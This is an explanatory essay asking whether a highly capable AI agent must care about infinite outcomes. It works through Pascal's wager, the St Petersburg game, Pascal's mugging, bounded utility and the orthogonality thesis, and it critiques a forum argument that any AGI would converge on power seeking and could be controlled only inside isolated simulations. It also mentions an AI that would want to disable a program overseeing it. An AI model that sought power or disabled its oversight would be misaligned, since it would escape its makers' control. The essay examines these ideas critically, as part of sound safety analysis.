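# Must a highly capable AI agent care about infinite outcomes?

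## What does it mean to care about an infinite outcome?

An infinite outcome is a state of the world that contains an infinite amount of something. Endless life is the oldest example. Others include a universe with infinitely many inhabitants and a factory that makes paperclips forever. Physicists and theologians argue about whether any such outcome is possible. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen, ask how much weight the agent should give to the mere possibility.

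Some people think any sufficiently capable agent, human or artificial, must let the possibility of an infinite outcome govern what it does, whatever goal it began with. Others think an agent can fully understand infinity and give it no weight without being any less capable. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because "caring about infinity" can mean several things, and an agent may do one of them without the others.

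### Utility, goals and capability

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers represent only the agent's preferences and need not track pleasure, money or moral worth. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it can calculate the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar the same, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so a person who follows expected utility theory takes the bet.

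A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means. If someone walks to the kitchen only to get coffee, coffee is the final goal and reaching the kitchen is an instrumental one. Capability is how well an agent can predict, plan and act to bring about whatever outcomes it is directed at. By this definition, a chess program built to lose is highly capable if it can get any opponent to checkmate it. The definition leaves open whether very capable agents tend to end up with particular goals. The orthogonality thesis, which concerns this question, claims that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

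### One infinite world, three agents

Three agents evaluate a hypothetical world with infinitely many paperclips. The counter's utility equals the number of paperclips. The satiable agent's utility is 1 − 2^(−n/1,000,000), where n is the number of paperclips. This is 0 with no paperclips, one half with a million and three quarters with two million, and it approaches 1 as n grows but never exceeds it. The coffee agent only wants coffee by noon.

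| Agent | Utility of 10 million clips | Utility of infinitely many clips | Chance of the infinite world (otherwise no clips) that it would prefer to 10 million clips for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 10,000,000 | ∞ | Any chance above zero |
| Satiable agent | About 0.999 | 1 | Above about 99.9% |
| Coffee agent | Clips make no difference | Clips make no difference | It has no preference |

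All three agents face the same infinite outcome and may understand it equally well. Only the counter assigns it infinite utility, which means it prefers any chance of the outcome, however small, to any finite amount of its other goods. The satiable agent prefers the infinite world to ten million clips by less than a thousandth of a unit, and more clips can't widen that gap. The coffee agent would turn down the infinite world if accepting it made coffee by noon even slightly less likely.

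Unbounded utility is different from infinite utility. An agent has unbounded utility when it assigns each outcome a finite value but those values have no upper limit (or no lower limit). An example is an agent that counts clips and is sure there can only be finitely many of them. It values a trillion clips at a trillion, and any larger number more. The satiable agent has bounded utility, which never goes above one fixed number or below another.

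An outcome can have infinite utility without containing an infinite amount of anything. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, mention a priceless artwork and true love as things that might be worth more than any finite sum of money. A person who would give up any finite sum for any chance of love, however small, assigns love infinite utility relative to money, even in a finite world.

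### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, made the best-known argument from infinite utility in the unfinished notes of his *Pensées*. He argued that believing in God, or at least taking steps to believe, is the best bet, but he did not try to prove that God exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs the argument from three premises. One concerns the payoffs: if God exists, wagering for God brings infinite utility, while every other combination of choice and fact brings some finite utility (f₁, f₂ or f₃). Another is that rationality requires a person to give God's existence some positive probability, p. The last is that rationality requires a person to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The calculation is then short:

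Wager for God: (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞

Wager against God: (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃) = some finite number

The symbol ∞ extends the ordinary number line and has its own arithmetic. Adding any finite number to ∞ gives ∞, and so does multiplying ∞ by any positive number. The size of p therefore doesn't affect the answer, which is the same for one chance in two as for one chance in a trillion. The sacrifices a religious life requires don't affect it either, provided they are finite. Hájek and Jackson call this the swamping effect of infinity.

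The same arithmetic raises a problem for Pascal's conclusion. Suppose a person buys one ticket in a lottery of a million and resolves to wager for God only if it wins. The expected utility of this plan is (1/1,000,000 × ∞) plus something finite, which is again ∞, the same as for wagering for God outright. Hájek concludes that the wager is invalid even if one grants all three premises. Jackson and Rogers reply that anyone should prefer a 0.9 chance of an infinite reward to a 0.1 chance. That seems right, but it requires replacing the simple ∞ with another kind of infinite quantity, one that shrinks when multiplied by a small probability.

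The premise about payoffs matters more than this technical fault for the question of what every capable agent must care about, because it is a claim about what a person values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Richard Swinburne's objection that the prospect of salvation may appeal more to some people than to others. It also includes the objection that a human being might appreciate an infinite reward only finitely. Someone who raises this second objection accepts that the outcome is infinite but denies that its utility is, which is the satiable agent's position.

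### The St Petersburg game

An infinity can also turn up in a calculation where no outcome is infinite. In the St Petersburg game, which goes back to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and then pays the player 2^k dollars, where k is the number of tosses. The player wins $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4 and, in general, 2^k dollars with probability 2^−k. Each possible length of the game adds exactly one dollar to the expected winnings:

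(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

An agent that maximizes expected dollars should pay any finite fee for a single game, even though it has a three-in-four chance of winning $4 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that none of the prizes has infinite value. The gamble as a whole has infinite expected value because the prizes have no upper limit.

A ceiling on the payout makes the expected winnings finite and small. Suppose the bank never pays more than 2^40 dollars, about $1.1 trillion. The first forty terms of the sum still contribute a dollar each. All the longer games together have a probability of 2^−40 and pay 2^40 dollars, so they contribute one more dollar, bringing the expected winnings to $41.

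Gabriel Cramér, writing to Nicolaus in 1728, proposed a limit on how much the player values money rather than on how much the bank can pay. He wrote that an enormous prize would give him no more pleasure than 10 or 20 million coins. In 1738, Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that more money is always worth something but each extra coin is worth less than the one before. This makes the game's expected utility finite if the prizes are in money and grow at the original rate. But the organizer can make the prizes grow fast enough to offset the declining value of each coin. If the prizes are worth 2^k units of utility, the expected utility is infinite again. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, only a limit on utility itself rules out every game of this kind.

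### Pascal's mugging

The St Petersburg game still needs an endless list of prizes, but a single large one is enough for Pascal's mugging, a problem named by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again, but it is still finite.

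The threat is improbable, but Yudkowsky's point was that it may not be improbable enough to offset its size. On some formal accounts of rational belief, the prior probability of a hypothesis depends on how much information it takes to describe it. The number 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, so making the threat that large barely lowers its probability. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

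Yudkowsky thought the original wager was easier to dismiss. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it, and since all the stakes are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel. But large finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. An AI that faithfully multiplied stakes by probabilities would act on any tiny imbalance left over, and ordinary concerns on Earth would barely affect its decisions. Yudkowsky offered no solution in 2007, but he wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

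The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into an offer in *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. This Pascal has an unbounded utility function that counts happy days of life, and the money in his wallet is worth one such day. He thinks the probability that the mugger will keep his word is one in 10 quadrillion, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair trade. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which gives an expected gain of 100 days against a loss of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. When Pascal admits doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

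Early in the dialogue, Pascal defends himself by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. He gives the mugger one chance in a thousand of returning 100 livres, and a much lower chance of returning 20,000. If his probabilities always fell at least as fast as the promises grew, no promise would be large enough to persuade him. He loses because he agrees to name one probability for any promise, however generous, before he hears the size of the offer. A ceiling on utility would also have saved him. If no future could be worth more to Pascal than a million happy days, the offer would be worth at most one ten-billionth of a happy day, or less than ten millionths of a second of happiness.

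### What would make the concern human-like?

Bostrom's "Infinite Ethics" (2011) discusses two opposing worries about infinity. One is fanaticism, which in general means preferring a tiny probability of a large enough payoff to any modest good that is certain. A fanatical agent would sacrifice anything finite for a small chance of an infinite payoff. This is Pascal's swamping effect applied to morality, and it makes relieving a famine negligible compared with a tiny increase in the probability of endless bliss.

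The opposite worry is that nothing finite makes any difference. The entry *infinities in ethics* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the example that an infinite universe will contain infinitely many whales whether or not you save the whales. A theory on which people should maximize the total value in the world therefore gives no reason to choose one outcome over the other, since adding a finite number to ∞ still gives ∞. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis.

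The paperclip agents show how much each worry depends on the utility function. Suppose the counter assigns some positive probability to the world containing infinitely many clips, whatever it does. Then every action available to it has an expected utility of ∞, and it has no reason to make even one clip. The satiable agent's utility is 1 in an infinite world regardless of what it does, so it can ignore that case and plan for the finite worlds, where its actions still matter. It would have no reason to prefer one action to another only if it were certain that the world is infinite. The number of clips in the universe never affects the coffee agent's decisions.

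Joe Carlsmith argues in *On infinite ethics* (2022) that being willing to be fanatical about infinities does not help an agent very much, because the hard problem is how to value different infinite outcomes, and gambles over them. An infinite world with two happy people for every miserable one looks better than a world with the proportions reversed. But both contain infinite happiness and infinite misery, so subtracting the misery from the happiness gives ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

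People find these problems troubling because of what they value. If someone thinks each life matters just as much however many others there are, the total value they care about has no obvious limit. An agent with a human-like concern for infinite outcomes cares about things like lives or happiness wherever they occur, adds them up, and lets the possibility of an infinite total affect its choices. How people behave when offered a gamble with a possible infinite payoff is a separate matter. An agent could know all the cosmology and set theory there is without caring about infinite outcomes in this way.

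### Five ways to ignore infinity

An agent can leave infinite outcomes out of its decisions in at least five ways, which differ in their drawbacks and in what they protect against.

An agent may not care about infinite outcomes because its goal doesn't mention them. The coffee agent is an example, and it neither misunderstands the world nor departs from expected utility theory. But this indifference depends on the exact goal. An agent that wants coffee by noon today doesn't care about infinite outcomes, but it would if it wanted as many cups as possible over all future time.

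An agent's utility may be bounded, in which case it gives infinite outcomes only limited weight. That weight can still decide its choice. The satiable agent values 10,000 clips at about 0.007 and infinitely many at 1, so it prefers a 1% chance of infinitely many, worth 0.01, to 10,000 for certain. If the chance fell below about 0.7%, it would take the 10,000 clips instead.

An agent may also give infinite outcomes a probability of zero. Zero times ∞ is 0, so the wager then gives the agent no reason to act, whatever it values. Hájek and Jackson observe that such certainty may seem dogmatic, since a person's evidence against God's existence could hardly be that decisive. It would also make a mistaken agent worse at predicting, and so less capable, because the agent could not correct its mistake. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the earlier probability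 by a factor that reflects the evidence, and zero times any finite number is zero.

Ignoring tiny probabilities is a less extreme policy. The French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that a reasonable person may disregard any event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. He noted that a healthy man of 56 pays no attention to the chance that he will die within the day, which the mortality tables of the time put at about that level. Under Buffon's rule, only the first thirteen prizes of the St Petersburg game count, and its expected value is $13. But the rule has trouble with events that have many possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shuffled pack of cards. Any particular order has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, so a person who ignored every outcome that unlikely would ignore every possible result of the shuffle. Nicholas Smith's modern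 version of the idea lets the threshold vary from one decision to the next. Any version of the policy blocks the mugger's argument but leaves Pascal's at full force when the agent considers an infinite outcome fairly likely, such as one chance in ten.

Finally, an agent may be unable to represent infinite utility. If its utilities have to be ordinary real numbers, it cannot enter ∞ in Pascal's table. This limits how the agent scores outcomes but need not affect what it knows. It could still prove theorems about infinite sets and describe an infinite universe correctly. Its utilities can also be unbounded, because each one can be finite without there being a limit on how large they get. An agent with unbounded utilities can still hand its wallet to Bostrom's mugger if the mugger promises a large enough finite payoff.

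## Why think that every capable agent must care?

In 2023, Donatas Lučiūnas gave a very direct argument for this view in several short posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The main post is *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle roughly any intellectual task, and alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

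1. Nobody can rule out an outcome of infinite utility, so its probability is above zero.
2. Any positive probability of infinite utility outweighs everything finite.
3. A capable agent maximizes expected utility.
4. So the possibility of infinite utility governs every capable agent, which will seek power whatever goal its makers gave it.

The agent would seek power because it doesn't know what the infinitely valuable outcome is or how to reach it, and power would help in almost any case. In Lučiūnas's words, "Whatever goal you will provide, AGI will converge to Power Seeking." He thought people could control an AGI only by keeping it inside fully isolated simulations.

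Readers received the posts badly. Lučiūnas remarked on the downvotes, and one commenter gave up on the discussion, complaining that the argument was too vague to disprove. But the posts are useful because they state the question directly. Lučiūnas asked readers to help him find a mistake, and the argument contains several, some much more serious than others.

### Can anyone rule out infinite utility?

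Lučiūnas based his claim about probability on two results in logic, which he took to show that some truths might be unknowable. He reasoned that the existence of an outcome with infinite utility could be one of them, so nobody can give it a probability of zero.

One of the results is Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. It says that if a formal system is consistent, can express basic arithmetic and has axioms a computer could list, then its language contains at least one sentence that the system can neither prove nor disprove. The theorem doesn't imply that every sentence is like this. Ordinary arithmetic disproves 2 + 2 = 5, for example, and a stronger system may settle a sentence that a weaker one cannot. Also, "An outcome with infinite utility exists" isn't a sentence of arithmetic.

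The other is the logician Frederic Fitch's paradox of knowability. Suppose a jar holds 214 coins and nobody ever finds out. Then the sentence "the jar holds 214 coins and nobody ever knows it" is true, but nobody can know that it is. Anyone who knew this would know how many coins there are, which would make the second half false. So if there are truths that nobody ever learns, there are also truths that nobody could learn. But the number of coins isn't one of these, since anyone could open the jar and count.

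Tor Økland Barstad, who debated Lučiūnas in the comments, argued that even if some truths may be unknowable, it doesn't follow that every statement might be one of them. Lučiūnas agreed, but he thought that most statements people can think of, such as "aliens exist", might be.

He didn't need either theorem, since inconclusive evidence is enough to leave an agent unsure. In a follow-up post, *God vs AI scientifically* (2023), Lučiūnas appealed instead to Hitchens's razor, the maxim that a claim made without evidence can be dismissed without evidence. He took it to mean that any proposition remains possible until someone disproves it, which is an odd use of a maxim for dismissing claims. Even so, one of his critics accepted that an unjustified claim has a credibility above zero, because otherwise the opposite claim would be certain. The critic added that its credibility depends on the number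 of rival claims.

The wording of the premise is harder to defend. One commenter on *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* objected that "outcome with infinite utility" may be nonsense, in which case it has no probability at all. Another compared it to dividing by zero. Lučiūnas replied that scientists don't dismiss the possibility that the universe is infinite. That is true and a good reason to give an infinite outcome a positive probability. But his premise is about infinite utility, and no discovery about the size of the universe could establish how much an agent values it.

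### When infinite gains and losses mix

The claim that any chance of infinite utility outweighs everything finite has a problem of its own. Barstad asked what happens if an action has a 99% chance of infinite positive utility and a 0.001% chance of infinite negative utility. If f is the finite utility of whatever happens otherwise, the expected utility is:

(0.99 × ∞) + (0.00001 × −∞) + (0.00999 × f) = ∞ − ∞

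The expression ∞ − ∞ has no defined value. Suppose it equaled 0. Since 1 + ∞ equals ∞, (1 + ∞) − ∞ would also be 0. But regrouping the terms gives 1 + (∞ − ∞), which would be 1. Any other finite value leads to a similar contradiction.

Mixed infinities are hard to avoid for an agent that reasons as Lučiūnas proposed. If it can't rule out an infinite reward for seeking power, it also can't rule out an infinite punishment for seeking power, or an infinite reward or punishment for doing nothing. If its utility function can take both infinite values, every option has an undefined expected utility, so the calculation doesn't favor seeking power or any other option.

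Lučiūnas answered that the breakdown of the mathematics isn't a valid objection, because the infinite outcome remains possible. He has a point, since an agent isn't safe just because its expected utilities are undefined. But what it would do then depends on the details of its design, so an undefined calculation doesn't support his claim that all such agents would do the same thing.

A rule that compares the probabilities of the infinite outcomes could repair the premise. Such a rule might prefer a 99% chance of heaven and a 0.001% chance of hell to the same chances reversed. Barstad said that the size of the chance would make a big difference to him, although standard expected value calculations don't reflect this. With such a rule, an agent that assigned infinite utilities would again have a way to choose, and a tiny difference in probability could decide the choice.

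Whether any difference remains depends on which other possibilities the agent considers. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan propose a "many muggers" response, modeled on the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. They argue that a person may discount the tiny chance of a great reward in a mugger's offer if there are many other, symmetrical chances of reward. The mugger's offer stands out only because he has just made it. They present this response as consistent with classical decision theory, so on their view an agent can refuse the mugger without abandoning expected utility.

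Lučiūnas faced a similar objection in the comments on *God vs AI scientifically*. He agreed that every wager has an opposite wager, but said that after weighing them all an agent is "left with power seeking", because it is always better to have more power. A commenter replied that if the wagers cancel, the agent is left with the goals it had before anyone mentioned wagers. More power is better all else being equal, but getting it takes effort and resources that the agent could use for something else.

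The commenter is right about an agent with ordinary finite goals. But Lučiūnas's reply is stronger if an agent assigns infinite utility to something. Power might raise the probability of many infinite rewards at once, and then the possibilities wouldn't be symmetrical and no finite sacrifice would be too great. His argument therefore depends on whether every capable agent assigns infinite utility to something.

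### Infinite by whose utility function?

An outcome has infinite utility only according to some utility function. The statement "an outcome with infinite utility exists" doesn't specify whose utility function is meant, and Lučiūnas's argument uses the statement in two senses.

It may mean that some possible utility function assigns infinite utility to some possible outcome. This is true, since the paperclip counter has such a function. But the counter's values give the coffee agent no reason to do anything, just as a chess program built to lose gives other chess programs no reason to lose.

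The statement may instead mean that the agent's own utility function gives some outcome infinite utility. An agent that maximizes expected utility would then have a reason to act on the possibility. But in this sense the statement is false of many agents, and they have no general reason to be unsure about it. The argument seems to work because it is hard to deny that something could be infinitely valuable by some standard, and we easily forget that the standard has to be the agent's own.

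If an agent's utilities all lie between 0 and 1, an infinite outcome with probability p can add at most p to the expected utility of an action, so a one-in-a-trillion chance adds at most a trillionth. The satiable agent values infinitely many paperclips at 1 and a single clip at about 0.0000007. If it had no clips, it would prefer one for certain to any chance below about 1 in 1.4 million of getting infinitely many.

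Lučiūnas repeatedly asked his critics to prove that no outcome has infinite utility. For the satiable agent, this is true because none of its utilities is greater than 1.

The agent can therefore give a probability of exactly zero to there being such an outcome without being dogmatic. A student taking an exam marked out of 100 may not know what the questions will be or how strict the examiner is, but she can still be certain that she won't get an infinite mark. Similarly, the satiable agent might think it 99% likely that the universe is infinite and change its mind whenever new evidence arrives. It would be just as willing as the counter to consider strange physics, but no discovery about the universe would give it a reason to expect a utility above 1.

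Even if an outcome could be infinitely valuable in itself, whether or not any agent's utility function reflects this, an agent would still need something in its design that made it act on this kind of value. Barstad gave the example of his belief that children ought not to be tortured for thousands of years. Even if that is correct, he wrote, the laws of physics don't prevent such torture, and a machine doesn't have to care about suffering just because it is intelligent. Lučiūnas's follow-up post argues instead from the case of an agent that is unsure what its own goal is.

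Agents with unbounded utility are a harder case. If each outcome has a finite utility, the one-line proof still shows that no single outcome has infinite utility. But a gamble over those outcomes can have infinite expected utility, as the St Petersburg game does. A similar argument could start from such gambles.

### Barstad's reply

Barstad said that some conceivable outcomes have infinite utility or disutility by his own preferences. But he thought a mind could be "extremely capable, and affect the world, and not 'care' about infinite outcomes." He also suggested that it makes most sense to ask whether infinite value is "possible" according to what a given agent is optimizing for.

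Earlier in the exchange, Barstad had listed four assumptions that would probably bring his view closer to Lučiūnas's if he accepted them:

- All agents have a utility function, or act exactly as if they did.
- They all maximize it in a straightforward way, without discounting infinities, for example.
- Their utility functions are about states of the universe.
- When infinite expected utilities come up, they usually favor one action over the others.

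Lučiūnas could defend the assumption about utility functions by appealing to LessWrong's definition of a rational agent, which he cited. Under that definition, a rational agent has a utility function and takes the action that maximizes it. Barstad rejected this as a definition of agents in general and gave humans as an example of agents that don't quite have utility functions. He added that the definition may matter less than how software with extreme and broad mental abilities would behave. Defining agents as expected utility maximizers leaves open whether every highly capable system is an agent.

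Barstad suggested that a system could consistently maximize its median reward rather than its expected reward. The median is the middle result, with at least half the probability at or above it and at least half at or below it. If such a system had to choose between 10 units for certain and a gamble with a 1% chance of infinite reward and a 99% chance of nothing, it would take the 10 units, because the gamble's median is 0 even though its expected value is infinite. Barstad didn't expect anyone to build this system, and it would have serious faults. For example, it would accept a 40% chance of losing everything to gain one extra unit. But it could understand the infinite reward perfectly well, and its rule isn't self-contradictory.

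The assumption about states of the universe is also optional. A designer could instead have an agent score its own conduct, for example by whether it followed its instructions at each step. Barstad's example of mixed infinities calls the last assumption into question.

Even someone who accepted all four wouldn't have to accept Lučiūnas's conclusion. The satiable agent has a utility function, maximizes it without discounting anything, and cares about a state of the universe, namely the number of paperclips in it. Infinite expected utilities never conflict for this agent, because it never has any. Lučiūnas would also have to assume that every capable agent's utility function assigns infinite utility to something, which is what he set out to show. Barstad had allowed for this when he said that he and Lučiūnas might still differ substantially even if he granted the list.

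### The urge to be rational

Barstad offered himself as a counterexample. He wrote that far-fetched possibilities of infinite utility don't dominate his behavior, although he finds the logic of Pascal's mugging simple. Lučiūnas answered that Barstad resists only because he lacks an "unavoidable urge to be rational", which an AGI would have. He added that people have phobias and take great risks for fun, so their behavior is a poor guide to what an AGI would do.

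This is a reasonable challenge to Barstad himself. He says that some outcomes have infinite utility by his own preferences, yet he doesn't let small chances of them determine how he lives. If he strictly maximized expected utility, he would have to either act on those chances or admit that his calculations were undefined. Barstad agreed that most superhuman AGIs would probably be more consistent than he is. His example shows that someone can understand the argument without being moved by it, but not that a far more capable mind would react the same way.

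The problem with Lučiūnas's answer is that an urge to be rational doesn't determine what an agent values. Suppose engineers improve the satiable agent until it estimates every probability as well as the evidence allows, makes no arithmetic errors and always acts on the result. It would then turn down one-in-a-trillion chances of infinitely many clips more reliably. The same improvements would make the counter pursue those chances more reliably, at least where its calculations favored one action, so the two agents' behavior would differ more.

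It is also disputed whether giving in to the mugger is rational. According to the essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, people generally consider a system irrational and flawed if it lets a mugger exploit an agent this way. Yudkowsky's refusal to pay reflects a similar judgment. These judgments don't prove that paying is irrational, and a committed fanatic could call them mistaken. But Lučiūnas treated the matter as beyond dispute. He compared the possibility of infinite utility to "I think therefore I am" and said that nothing is more rational than complying with it.

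He also argued that susceptibility to Pascal's mugging isn't a weakness, because it is useful to take unlikely events seriously. His examples were making risky investments with high returns, running scientific experiments and removing threats before they materialize. These are good reasons to pay attention to small probabilities, but none of them requires infinite utility. An investor who pays $1 million for a 1% chance of $500 million has an expected return of $5 million. An agent with bounded utility would also make this investment if its ceiling were high enough that it still valued $500 million nearly 500 times as much as $1 million.

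## Can an agent understand infinite outcomes and still not value them?

Barstad thought a mind could be extremely capable without caring about infinite outcomes. His claim is a special case of the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He meant that an agent could have almost any combination of intelligence level and final goal.

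Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to capability. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers don't count an agent as rational unless its goals are reasonable too. He said an AI might have goals such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi indefinitely.

Bostrom claimed only that "more or less" any combination of intelligence and final goals is possible. Armstrong defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but admits that it is false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wanted to be much less efficient wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and an agent couldn't function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to work with. A goal that gives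 no weight to infinite outcomes can easily fall outside both categories.

### The argument from being paid

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly work toward, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent doesn't have to be complicated, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and that any difficulty it has in pursuing the goal comes from the goal itself.

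The strong form matters more here, because someone who thinks every capable agent must care about infinite outcomes could accept the weak form and add that the indifferent agents all have some defect that limits what they can do.

Yudkowsky's argument for the strong form begins with aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out what to do. They would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and which plan would produce a lot of them. They would also keep eating, because they couldn't make paperclips if they starved. The answers to these questions don't depend on why anyone is asking, so another mind could work them out and act on them without being paid, just because it wants paperclips.

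*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a newer version of the argument. It argues that a parent who had to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family wouldn't stop selling them after realizing that cubes are boring, and neither would an AI stop making them if its actions depended directly on calculating how to make the most cubes.

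The argument covers only goals that someone could achieve if paid to. It doesn't cover making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, for example, because no payment would make that possible. The argument also assumes that an agent can think just as well when it wants something for its own sake as when it is paid to pursue it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned this in the comments on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an earlier copy of Yudkowsky's entry. He thought 99% confidence was far too high if the thesis meant that agents with any goal could be equally efficient. For example, the most useful learning algorithms might naturally optimize an AI's own sensory signals, and redirecting those algorithms toward something in the outside world might take a constant share of the AI's resources. He expected a small loss of efficiency to be "regrettable but far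 from catastrophic".

Christiano's doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't favor agents that value infinite outcomes. If making an AI care about a bridge in the outside world has a downside, making it care about endless happiness there should have one too.

### Armstrong's constructions

Armstrong defends the thesis by describing ways to build an intelligent agent with any goal. The simplest is to build an AI that maximizes a utility function, then replace the function while keeping the same planning and data analysis. But many AI designs have no separate utility function to replace, so he offers other methods.

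One argument begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes any reward signal but would need impossible amounts of computation. Armstrong imagines a similar super-agent with a goal G, which must design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G. If the super-agent can succeed, an intelligent agent with goal G is possible. Anyone who says such an agent is impossible has to say that no designer, however intelligent, could produce one, and that a human society would fail even with a million years and every incentive to succeed.

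Another of Armstrong's constructions is modeled on a person with a gun to their head. A human-level AI that wants to survive shares a system with a simple program that measures progress toward G and punishes or erases the AI if progress stops. The threat changes what the AI works on without making it less intelligent. This is a less convincing example of an agent with goal G, because the AI's own final goal is still survival and it would have a reason to disable the program. Armstrong suggests, however, that a human-like AI would come to adopt G as its own goal.

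His best construction uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose the Oracle is connected to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI can ask what each available action would lead to and pick the one that best achieves G. The combined system is then a superintelligent agent with goal G. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to explain why nobody could build an Oracle, or why it would stop giving accurate answers when the questioner had the wrong goal.

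Armstrong argues that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals of agents that people could build, but he doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for them.

### A bridge in 2040

Suppose an engineering firm builds an agent that is very good at mathematics and physics. Its utility is 1 if a particular bridge stands on January 1, 2040, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes expected utility and controls the bridge's maintenance budget.

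Many of the agent's beliefs involve infinity. It uses calculus, which relies on the limits of infinite sequences, to predict how the cables will stretch. It can prove that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the universe is infinite, based on the astronomical evidence. It even gives a 1% probability to a stranger's claim that he will give everyone endless happiness in return for the whole repair budget.

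The agent compares three plans. For simplicity, suppose only the stranger's offer comes with any chance of endless happiness. The last column shows how someone would evaluate the plans if they assigned infinite utility to endless happiness and finite utility to everything else.

| Plan | Chance of endless happiness | Chance that the bridge stands in 2040 | Expected utility for the bridge agent | Expected utility for someone who assigns endless happiness infinite utility |
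|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the cables | 0 | 97% | 0.97 | Finite |
| Repaint the bridge | 0 | 90% | 0.90 | Finite |
| Pay the stranger | 1% | 70% | 0.70 | ∞ |

To evaluate the stranger's offer, the agent lists the ways things could turn out. Suppose the bridge has a 70% chance of standing whether or not the stranger keeps his promise. There is then a 0.7% chance of endless happiness with the bridge standing and a 0.3% chance of endless happiness with the bridge collapsed. If the stranger is lying, there is a 69.3% chance that the bridge stands and a 29.7% chance that it collapses. The expected utility of paying him is therefore:

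(0.007 × 1) + (0.003 × 0) + (0.693 × 1) + (0.297 × 0) = 0.70

Infinity affects which outcomes the agent lists and how probable it thinks they are, but not their utilities, which depend only on the bridge. Any future with the bridge gets 1, and any future without it gets 0, even one with infinitely many happy people. The expected utility of any plan is therefore the probability that the bridge will stand.

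Raising the stranger's credibility from 1% to 99% would therefore still leave his offer ranked last. The agent would accept the offer if he could also strengthen the bridge enough to give it a 98% chance of standing, but endless happiness would then be a side effect. Proof that the universe is infinite wouldn't change the ranking either.

The word "particular" in the agent's goal matters. Suppose the agent only wanted a bridge of this design to stand somewhere, and an infinite universe would be sure to contain one. The 60% chance of an infinite universe would guarantee an expected utility of at least 0.6. Replacing the cables would score 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.97) = 0.988, and repainting would score 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.90) = 0.96, so the agent would still replace the cables. But if it became certain that the universe was infinite, every plan would score 1 and it would have no reason to do anything.

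Yudkowsky's argument from payment applies directly to the agent that cares about one particular bridge. A human engineer who would receive a million dollars if the bridge stood in 2040 would estimate the same probabilities as the agent and replace the cables. She might also long for eternal life, but this wouldn't help her estimate how fast steel corrodes. Offering her eternal life as the reward could even lead her to choose a worse plan. If she gave it infinite utility and used Pascal's arithmetic, a 97% chance and a 1% chance of receiving it would both have infinite expected utility, so she would have no reason to prefer the safer plan.

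Armstrong's Oracle could also do most of the bridge agent's work. It would calculate the three probabilities, using whatever mathematics of infinity it needed, and a few lines of code, which would not need to represent infinity, would pick the highest.

### Is such an agent likely?

The bridge agent counts against the claim that every capable agent must value infinite outcomes, because one possible exception is enough. It doesn't show how common agents without that value would be. The orthogonality thesis also allows for superintelligent agents obsessed with infinite happiness and others that want an infinite number of bridges.

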